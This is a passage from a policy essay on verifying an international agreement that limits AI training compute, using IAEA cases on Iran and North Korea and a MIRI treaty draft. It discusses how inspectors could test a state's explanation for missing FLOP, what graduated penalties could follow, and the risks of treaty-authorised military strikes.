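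That may well be true. But the inspectors could calculate from the dilution how much uranium the tank had held, and therefore how much had come from the laboratory. That amount was less than Iran had declared in 2003, by more than measurement error could explain. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024 and withdrew the correction in October. The agency later found particles with the laboratory's signature at Turquzabad also, although it acknowledged that it had told Iran about the match only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply.

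The sabotage explanation is much harder to test. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at Turquzabad, and in 2022 they asked whether any had filmed the saboteurs. Iran said the owners had installed the cameras only after the publicity of September 2018. The agency replied that published photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there before then. In May 2025, Iran presented documents and the printed text of two emails, which it said revealed a network of Iranians and foreigners who might have planted the uranium. The agency did not think this was enough to change its assessment.

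Sabotage could explain the particles, and Iran has enemies with the means and motive. But it does not explain why containers left Turquzabad in 2018, some apparently intact, or why the agency had other evidence of a uranium plant at Varamin. A saboteur would also have needed uranium with the same signature as the laboratory's, from the laboratory or its foreign supplier.

### Iran's objections and the Board's finding

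In its formal reply, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran objected mainly to the origin of the evidence. It said the agency's main assessments came entirely from Israel, which it called a "staunch enemy", and relied on forged documents and photographs of doubtful authenticity. It also said the agency had raised some claims without first discussing them with Iran, and that no Iranian media had published photographs of the site before the publicity.

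The objection has some force for Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, where the agency's account of what happened in 2003 relied partly on photographs. Inspectors matched pictures of Marivan with satellite images, the outline of nearby mountains and, later, the buildings they saw there. This shows where the pictures were taken, but not what the devices in them were for. The objection is much weaker for the uranium particles, because inspectors collected those themselves. If a compute inspectorate thinks a photograph or record disproves a state's answer, it should show that evidence to the state.

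Iran also argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* explains that the earlier inquiry concerned possible weapons work, while the later one concerned whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material. Iran had a better point about Lavisan-Shian. In an earlier note circulated by the IAEA, Iran recalled that inspectors had found no contamination there in 2004 and that the agency had then called Iran's account of the demolition coherent. New information can lead inspectors to question an answer they once accepted, so an honest state has reason to keep its records after a question seems settled.

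The agency stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian in 2022 and Marivan in 2023, calling both "no longer outstanding at this stage". It had run out of ways to investigate, but it did not regard either matter as resolved or change its view of what Iran had done. It is sensible for an inspectorate to have a category for matters it has stopped pursuing but not resolved, because otherwise it must keep asking a question that nobody will answer or pretend to be satisfied.

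In *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) quote the IAEA's complaint that "inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations" seriously obstructed its work. The three are long-standing critics of Iran and describe its conduct as an elaborate cover-up. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, was more restrained. According to UN News (2025), he told the Board on 9 June 2025 that Iran had failed to give technically credible explanations for the particles at three sites, and that the agency could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

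Three days later, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. According to DW, 19 countries voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained. The Board added that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material, according to a BBC report in the Saudi Gazette. The Board found Iran in breach because of how it had answered, without finding that it had built a bomb or establishing where the missing uranium was. A duty to explain would make roughly the same conduct punishable in a compute agreement.

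Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that same month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) noted that inspectors had still not returned to those sites by mid-November. Bomb damage plausibly explains some of the delay, but it cannot excuse the answers Iran gave in the six years before the attack.

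### A training run that crashed

Inspectors judging a training run would depend mostly on records, because they would have no particles to test. Suppose 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP are unaccounted for in one quarter at a data center with 8,000 H100s. The state explains that a permitted run crashed and the developer had to restart it.

A single crashed run could explain the gap only if the developer had an exemption for a larger run. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues generally permits runs only up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so without an exemption the developer would have had to lose the equivalent of at least three complete runs.

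Suppose a medical model with 70 billion parameters needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The chips would complete that run in about 14.6 days at half their peak 16-bit speed. If the first attempt failed after 8.8 days, it would have used almost exactly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors should then ask why the developer started again from the beginning. Developers normally save copies of a model during training so that a crash costs them only the work since the last copy. There are innocent reasons to discard everything, such as an error in the training data that had spoiled the model from the start, but the state should be able to say which applied. It could support its account with several kinds of record:

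| Record | Would support the crash | Would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | two jobs with the same code, the first ending in an error | a first job that finished normally or ran different code |
| Saved copies of the model | one series that stops at 60%, then another from the beginning | a second series that starts from an already trained model |
| Fault reports and repair orders | entries from the day of the crash | entries that someone wrote after the inspectorate's question |
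| Power readings | about nine days of training, a sudden drop, then about 15 more days | no interruption, or training at times when the log lists none |
| Hashes of network traffic | the same training data entering the cluster twice | different data during the first attempt |
| Measurements of the model's errors during training | two similar curves up to the point of the crash, unless the developer fixed the data | curves that suggest two unrelated models |

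Some records are much easier to forge than others. An operator can write a false fault report in minutes, but it cannot change power readings that the inspectors' own sensor has already recorded. The most convincing explanation would draw on the operator's records and at least one record that the operator never controlled.

Even if the crash was genuine, the copy saved on day eight is a working model, perhaps a capable one, that took three times the compute of a run the draft would ban. A dishonest developer could declare a crash, keep that copy and train the permitted model separately. Inspectors should therefore ask what happened to the saved copies, as well as how the FLOP were used.

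### How much a failed answer proves

Suppose the state produces none of these records. In the earlier example of an inspectorate with one imperfect test, only about 1.6% of anomalies were real violations. Assume that 90% of violators fail to produce records, compared with 10% of innocent states, so that the failure is nine times likelier for a violator. Out of 1,000 anomalies, the results would be:

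16 violations × 0.90 ≈ 14 failures to produce records

984 innocent anomalies × 0.10 ≈ 98 failures to produce records

14 ÷ (14 + 98) ≈ 13%

The chance of a violation has risen eightfold, which is a strong reason to investigate further. But about seven in eight of the states that failed would be innocent, so a failure is only weak proof of a breach.

The assumption of nine is only illustrative, because there is no record of how often honest data centers lose their logs. The result also depends heavily on the starting chance:

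| Chance of a violation before the answer | Failure 3 times likelier for a violator | 9 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 1.6% | 5% | 13% | 33% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 88% |

The 20% row corresponds to an anomaly that two independent tests have flagged. A missing log raises the probability of a violation far more in that case than after a single alarm, so inspectors would gain more from running a second test before they ask for an explanation than from arguing over the answer afterwards. To raise the probability from 1.6% to 95%, a missing record would have to be almost 1,200 times more likely for a violator than for a compliant party, and no missing record could plausibly be that informative.

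The ratio also depends on the treaty's record-keeping rules. If operators may delete logs after a few days, perhaps 45% of innocent states would fail to produce them. A violator would then be only twice as likely as an innocent state to fail, and a failure would raise the chance of a violation from 1.6% to about 3%.

A false answer is usually stronger evidence of a violation than a missing one. If half of violators but only 1% of innocent states gave an answer that the physical evidence contradicted, such an answer would raise the chance of a violation from 1.6% to 45%. The chance would not rise further because innocent states sometimes lie too, for instance to hide a permitted military project or an official's incompetence.

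The effects of repeated failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Two independent failures, each nine times likelier for a violator, would raise the chance that a state is violating the agreement from 1.6% to 57%. But if the job log and the saved copies were on the same broken storage system, the second failure adds almost no evidence. Iran's case is more serious in this respect because its explanations failed for different reasons at different sites. The starting chance was also much higher than 1.6%, since Iran had already admitted in 2003 to undeclared uranium experiments.

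The same calculation also helps honest states. On the original assumptions, good records lower the estimated probability that the state committed a violation from 1.6% to about 0.2%, or one in 550. That should normally be enough to settle the question.

### Supporting an answer without revealing secrets

The best evidence for the crash explanation would include the developer's code, its data and the model itself. Managed access can protect confidential information in a server room, but inspectors would need another method to check a model without seeing it.

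One method is to re-run part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose such a "mutually verified" data center, which would perform computations without revealing the inputs to either side. For the crashed run, it could work as follows:

1. During training, the operator saves a copy of the model every hour and gives inspectors a hash of each one. The hash fixes the contents without disclosing them.
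2. When the inspectorate asks about the missing FLOP, it picks a few of the roughly 210 hours in the first attempt at random.
3. The operator sends the trusted data center the code, the data and the saved copy from the start of each chosen hour, all encrypted.
4. The trusted computers check the copies against the hashes, repeat the hour's training and compare the result with the next saved copy.
5. Inspectors learn only whether the results match, and the computers then erase everything.

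An hour's work on 8,000 chips would take a trusted cluster of 128 similar chips about 62 hours. Three such clusters could check three hours in under three days. If the entire first attempt was an invention, a single check would probably expose it. If the operator had used a third of those hours for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, three checks would catch it about 70% of the time:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

Keeping the copies would not cost much. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 210 copies would take up about 30 terabytes, plus the extra data the software needs to resume training.

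Checking is harder than this outline suggests. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same training, because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. The trusted computers would therefore have to accept a near match, and an operator might exploit that margin to cheat. An operator could also write code or choose data that pass the comparison while concealing the purpose of the work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems, along with the trusted clusters themselves and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

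The method was therefore not ready for use between rivals when researchers assessed it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and wrote that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. In 2025, Harack and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful and judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun at once, it would have taken until about 2030, but the diplomacy of 2026 has not committed governments to it.

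Part of the difficulty is political, because each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a flaw in the chips, the software or the building. A third country could host the data center, but the chips would probably still come from a company in one of the rival states or its allies. Scher and Thiergart also discuss an AI system, trusted by both sides, that could examine the secret records and report only its conclusion. Human inspectors would not see the code, but each side would need to trust the AI system as well as the computers running it.

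Scher and Thiergart point out that until such tools exist, more physical access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could choose the hours and watch the operator repeat the work on its own chips, while an agreed outside expert examines the code on site. This would reveal more to the expert than such tools would, and protect inspectors less against rigged hardware. It is probably the realistic choice for an agreement signed in the next year or two. Operators could start recording hashes immediately so that better tools could later check today's training runs.

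## What should follow from an unsatisfactory explanation

After a poor answer, officials may conclude that the matter is unresolved, that they cannot verify compliance, or that the state has broken the agreement. These conclusions are easy to confuse, and they justify different responses.

If the state with 2,000 missing H100s has papers covering 1,400 of them and inspectors are still asking about the other 600, the matter is unresolved. That term describes the inquiry and implies nothing about the state's conduct. An unresolved matter justifies more questions and visits, but nothing that places a heavy burden on the state.

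If the inquiry is complete and nobody can establish where the chips are, the governing body can conclude that it cannot verify compliance. It may then reasonably limit the activities it can no longer verify, for example by requiring approval for each new chip delivery. Punishment would be inappropriate, because an honest state with a bankrupt supplier could also be unable to account for its chips.

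Only a finding of breach, meaning that the state has broken a particular obligation, justifies penalties. That obligation may be the ban on large training runs or the duty to answer questions and admit inspectors. The penalty should fit the obligation broken, since a government that refuses to admit inspectors may not have trained a banned model.

### Special inspections

Under nuclear safeguards, an inadequate explanation can lead to a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine number of visits or gives inspectors access to additional information or places. Paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, lets the IAEA make one if it considers that the information it has, "including explanations from the State", is "not adequate" for it to fulfil its responsibilities.

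The IAEA can seek a visit if it judges that a state's explanation leaves it unable to do its job. It does not have to disprove the explanation or suspect a violation. This threshold is low, but the consequence is also mild, because a visit may clear the state. A compute agreement could combine a low threshold and a mild consequence in the same way.

Paragraph 77 is the weak point because it requires the IAEA to consult the state first and allows access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the matter goes to dispute settlement, unless the Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent. In that case, the Board can call on the state to act at once, but it cannot enforce access itself.

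### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). On 4 May 1992, North Korea submitted its first declaration, which listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearly complete plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. It showed inspectors about 100 grams of plutonium, roughly an eightieth of the IAEA's "significant quantity", and said it had separated the plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

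*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) explains several ways in which the inspectors' samples contradicted this account. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. Swipes from inside the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the material, pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium traces in the waste and the glove boxes also had a different mix of isotopes from the declared plutonium, though all of it had supposedly come from the same fuel. The fuel itself appeared to have been in use for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

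Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that North Korea's declared plutonium and declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA (1993)). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium and waste it had not declared. The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. According to Albright, inspectors thought that extra fuel from an older research reactor would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while extra fuel from the Yongbyon reactor could have yielded several kilograms.

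North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the IAEA had misjudged how the fuel's exposure varied inside the reactor. These were serious answers, and some American and IAEA officials believed that a few of the inconsistencies could have innocent causes. But neither answer explained the glove boxes, and North Korea supplied few operating records that might have supported its account.

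Inspectors therefore went looking for the waste. Separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of it, by Blix's figures, so it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. American satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites at Yongbyon. At one, someone had covered the ground with earth and planted trees. The other was a building with two storeys in early pictures that appeared to have only one in later pictures, because earth had been heaped around the lower floor. IAEA officials had visited that building in September 1992, before they knew about the buried floor, and had seen only military equipment.

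Blix first asked for an informal visit, relying on North Korea's earlier invitation to see any site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and objecting to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had ever sought at an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency had concluded that North Korea's information, "including explanations", was not adequate.

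On 25 February, the Board decided that access was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced it would withdraw from the NPT. In its statement, North Korea called the intelligence an American fabrication and predicted that opening one military site would lead to a demand to open the next. The IAEA replied that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection, offered to discuss ways to protect secrets, and pointed out that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three-month notice period.

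On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach for denying access, and separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material to weapons. It did not decide how much plutonium North Korea had. It referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect.

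The inspectors never got their samples. A year later, in May 1994, North Korea began unloading the reactor, which held better evidence. The IAEA wanted to choose a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, which would have shown whether the original fuel was still there. North Korea refused and, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about, emptied the reactor so fast that by 2 June the IAEA could no longer do this. The Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

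The crisis ended in a deal that October. North Korea froze its programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. Under the deal, inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the waste sites. Critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop something it should never have started, though Fischer notes that nobody offered a credible alternative. About a decade after the declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it, and North Korea later acquired nuclear weapons.

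Paragraph 73 worked well until it needed North Korea's consent. Within about nine months, the inspectors recognised a bad explanation, identified the places where they could test it and obtained the Board's support. But they had no consequence available that North Korea feared more than an inspection.

A compute agreement would face the same problem, with less time to respond. During a three-month notice of withdrawal, 8,000 H100s running at half their 16-bit peak could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the limit in the MIRI draft. Monitoring should therefore continue throughout any notice period, and chip deliveries should stop on the day a state gives notice. The first question about an anomaly must also come with an order to preserve logs and saved models, because an operator can destroy them much faster than North Korea could empty a reactor.

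### A graduated response for compute

Between a poor answer and sanctions there is room for several smaller steps. The deadlines and majorities in this outline are guesses, like those in the MIRI draft:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | How quickly | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second question | the answer is incomplete, or nobody can check it | the inspectorate's staff | sent in 24 hours, answered in 3 days | the state gives an answer that others can check |
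| Expert review | the two sides still disagree about the evidence | the inspectorate's head, choosing from an agreed list | 7 days | the experts accept the explanation |
| Access | the review fails, the state does not answer, or two independent tests flag the site | automatic, unless three-quarters of a broad council vote to stop it | 24 hours | inspectors settle the question |
| Extra monitoring | the visit leaves the question open | the inspectorate's head | 3 days | it lapses after 90 days unless the council renews it |
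| Temporary halt at the site | strong evidence that a banned run is under way, or refused access to a flagged site | the inspectorate's head for 3 days, then a council majority for up to 14 | hours | it lapses, or inspectors clear the site |
| Loss of chip supply | the council cannot verify compliance, and the state is blocking further checks | two-thirds of the council | 30 days after a warning | automatically, after a satisfactory inspection |
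| Referral and sanctions | the council finds a serious breach | three-quarters of the council, without the accuser or the accused | 30 days, including a hearing | the state repairs the breach, with a review every 90 days |

The state with the bankrupt supplier would face only the earlier steps on this list. Experts might compare its invoice with insurance and shipping records, and inspectors might visit its warehouses. If the 2,000 chips did not turn up, the state would face extra monitoring, and the council would record their location as unverified. The state would keep its chip supply if it kept cooperating. There would be no reason to halt any of its data centers, because nothing would point to a banned run at a particular site.

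A suspected run in progress needs a faster response, because the first three steps can take 12 days, long enough for 8,000 H100s to perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors with strong evidence should be able to go straight to access or a halt, and hear the explanation afterwards.

Referral does not have to be a punishment. When Libya gave up its secret weapons programmes, the IAEA's Board reported Libya's past violations to the Security Council in 2004 "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation. Goldschmidt points out that no sanctions followed. A compute agreement should give similar treatment to a state that reports its own violation, or few states will do so.

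### The cost of stopping an innocent data center

The temporary halt is the hardest step to justify, because it may come before anyone has proved a breach. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, stopping 8,000 of them would cost the operator about $384,000 a day, or $5.4 million over 14 days, and some customers might leave for good.

Most of that money could be lost at innocent sites. In the earlier calculation, a state that failed to produce records after a single alarm had a 13% chance of being in violation. If the inspectorate halted 100 sites in this position for three days each, it would stop 87 innocent ones, at a cost of about $100 million, and interrupt at most 13 violations, or nearly $8 million per violation. After two independent failures, when the chance of a violation is 57%, the cost to innocent sites falls to less than $1 million per violation.

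A halt is also useful only while the run is going. Once the run has finished, inspectors need the logs and the saved model, and an order to preserve them imposes almost no burden.

The halt could be limited to disconnecting the fast links between groups of chips, rather than cutting power. This would make large-scale training impractical but let the site keep answering users' requests. Many innocent customers would keep their service, such as a hospital that relied on the site to read scans. This would not work for every model, since the largest may need those links even to answer a question.

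The MIRI draft contains two useful precedents. Article IV would let the inspectorate pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. The pause would have no time limit and would last until the inspectorate judged the run safe. Under Article III, the Director-General could change the training thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Halts should follow the Article III model with a much shorter limit, so that they expire if the inspectorate does nothing.

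### Automatic or discretionary consequences

Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council agree on the consequences of a nuclear breach before it knew which state they would affect, so that rule-breakers could not count on an ally on the Council. Once the IAEA had found a state in breach and asked for help, the Council would automatically order the state to give the agency wider access. If the state was still not cooperating after 60 days, it would have to suspend its sensitive nuclear work. If it defied that order too, every country would have to end military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt chose military cooperation because ending it would not hurt the population.

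Goldschmidt believed that such a rule would probably have brought Iran's case to the Council in 2003, before its main enrichment plant was operating, instead of in 2006. The American export rules of 2022, with their two 60-day periods, use a similar idea. A consequence with a known date is harder to bargain away, and nobody has to take the blame for singling out a state.

But the process would not really be automatic, because the Council would still have to adopt a new resolution at each stage, and any permanent member could veto it. A truly automatic rule would be too rigid, because it would treat a lost invoice and a hidden data center alike if the state missed the same deadline for explaining them. A state could also learn to submit just enough paperwork by each deadline to get a new one.

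It seems best to make consequences automatic when they impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Follow-up questions, preservation orders and access for inspectors can follow from a fixed trigger. A long halt, a cut in chip supply or sanctions should be decided by people who can weigh the circumstances and answer for the result. Restrictions should usually end automatically once inspectors are satisfied, so that no rival can keep them in place.

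### Appeals, compensation and abusive requests

Under INFCIRC/153, most disputes can go to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. If any of the three is not chosen, the president of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment, but up to 60 days may pass before anyone can ask for that. An operator with a halted data center would need a standing panel that could rule within, say, 48 hours. An appeal should be able to lift the halt but not the order to preserve evidence.

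An arms control body has lost a case before an outside tribunal, though governments may dislike outside judges. In 2002, the OPCW's member states dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) recounts that a tribunal of the International Labour Organization set the decision aside because Bustani had not had a chance to defend himself before an independent body, and ordered the OPCW to pay damages. But this was an employment dispute, and no government had to accept an adverse ruling about its weapons.

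INFCIRC/153 offers states little compensation. The IAEA repays extraordinary expenses that result from a specific request by the agency only if it agreed to beforehand. A compute agreement could instead set up a fund that paid the rental value of halted chips whenever inspectors found nothing wrong. A fund of $50 million would cover about nine 14-day halts of the size in the example. An operator that had failed to keep the required records should receive less or nothing, since better records might have made the halt unnecessary. Compensation would also make the head of the inspectorate consider the cost before ordering a halt.

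Penalties for abusive inspection requests have to be narrow, because accusers already seem reluctant to make requests. No state has ever used the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A compute agreement should penalise an accuser that knew its evidence was false or hid facts that contradicted it, but not one that was merely mistaken. The agreement could make a dishonest accuser pay the costs and suspend its right to request inspections for a year. That accuser should still be able to ask questions, because even a dishonest government sometimes notices a real violation.

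### The MIRI draft's vetoes and penalties

Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, though it could grow. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the inspectorate. If the Council determined that a state had violated the agreement, Article XI(3) would let it:

- require more monitoring or further restrictions on AI activities
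- make the state give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force

This list includes most of the steps a graduated response needs, but the draft does not match them to particular breaches, set deadlines for them or explain how they end. It also has no equivalent of the finding in nuclear safeguards that inspectors are "not able to verify" compliance. Without one, the Council would have to either declare a violation in the case of the bankrupt manufacturer or leave Article XI(3) unused.

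The vetoes are a bigger problem. If the suspicious site were in Texas, the United States could block the inspection, then the finding of a violation, then every penalty. China could do the same for a site in Guizhou. The draft does not exclude a member from decisions about itself, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections.

Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making has to reflect who holds power over AI, since no agreement would work without the United States and China. They would also give each country its own verification programme and unfiltered access to everything the inspectorate collects. If the United States vetoed a collective response, China would therefore still learn the facts, but it would have to act alone or do nothing.

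Experience with chemical weapons suggests that great powers escape formal findings even without a veto. The Convention's final deadline for destroying declared stockpiles was 29 April 2012. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90% of its stockpile and Russia 60%. Libya was also going to be late, after a breakdown at its disposal plant and a civil war. In December 2011, the member states made special arrangements for all three without invoking the Convention's article on sanctions. Iran objected that the decision neither recognised non-compliance nor reported it to the United Nations. The leniency was sensible, because the three were late in destroying weapons they had declared. But the members would probably have been less lenient with a small country with few allies.

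The United States and China will probably insist on a veto over sanctions, but they have less need for a veto over factual findings. The draft could let the inspectorate's technical staff report, without a vote, that they could not verify what a site had been doing. Neither government could then suppress that conclusion, though each could still prevent the Council from acting on it.

### Protective Actions

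Article XII would let a single state act without waiting for the Council. If there were "credible evidence" that anyone was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to, a party could take "necessary and proportionate" action to prevent it. This could mean sabotaging computers, seizing chips or destroying a data center by military force. Except in emergencies, the state would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

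The draft limits this power. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it would have to reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical". Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements, and the Council would review each action afterwards.

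Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that governments which understood this would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Writing the threat of force into the treaty would make it clearer to a potential violator and let the parties attach conditions to its use. The draft also sets short deadlines for answering questions, because a government is more likely to hold off on force if a ruling will come within days.

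One objection is that the threat could start a war between nuclear powers. A government whose data center has just been destroyed will dispute that the attack was proportionate, and its promise not to retaliate covers only proportionate attacks. Scher and colleagues could answer that the danger exists anyway and that a clear warning makes an attack less likely to be needed. That answer is plausible for a small country or a company but much weaker for the United States and China. Each would doubt that the other dared to carry out the threat, and a mistake between them would do the most harm.

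The other main danger is a mistaken attack. The draft does not define "credible evidence" or require an independent body to examine that evidence before an attack. In the earlier example, two independent failures to explain an anomaly raised the chance of a violation to only 57%, so more than four in ten attacks made on that basis would hit a state that had kept the agreement. Article II's presumption about the aim of unauthorised training makes this worse, because the hospital that slightly overran its budget might satisfy the first condition for an attack. The proportionality requirement should still protect the hospital, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

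The reply is that waiting for certainty could be fatal. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and if a project carried that risk, a 57% chance that it existed would be alarming enough. But few breaches would carry that risk. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would use about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone could download in 2025. Better algorithms will make runs of that size more dangerous over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but crossing it is poor evidence of an emergency on its own.

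Using force can also leave the coalition unable to check whether the dangerous work has stopped. Article XII would end an action once the coalition certified that it had, and certifying this normally requires inspectors on the ground. Months after the strikes of June 2025, inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed sites.

The Council's review would do little to restrain the two strongest parties, because either could veto a finding against its own attack. If the parties want Article XII, they should remove the Article II presumption from it and require evidence of an imminent danger, not only of a broken limit. A standing technical panel, with no members from the attacking or accused state, should examine that evidence before any attack. Forty-eight hours would be enough for a preliminary opinion in most cases, and a government that could not wait that long would have to explain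 why in its public statement.
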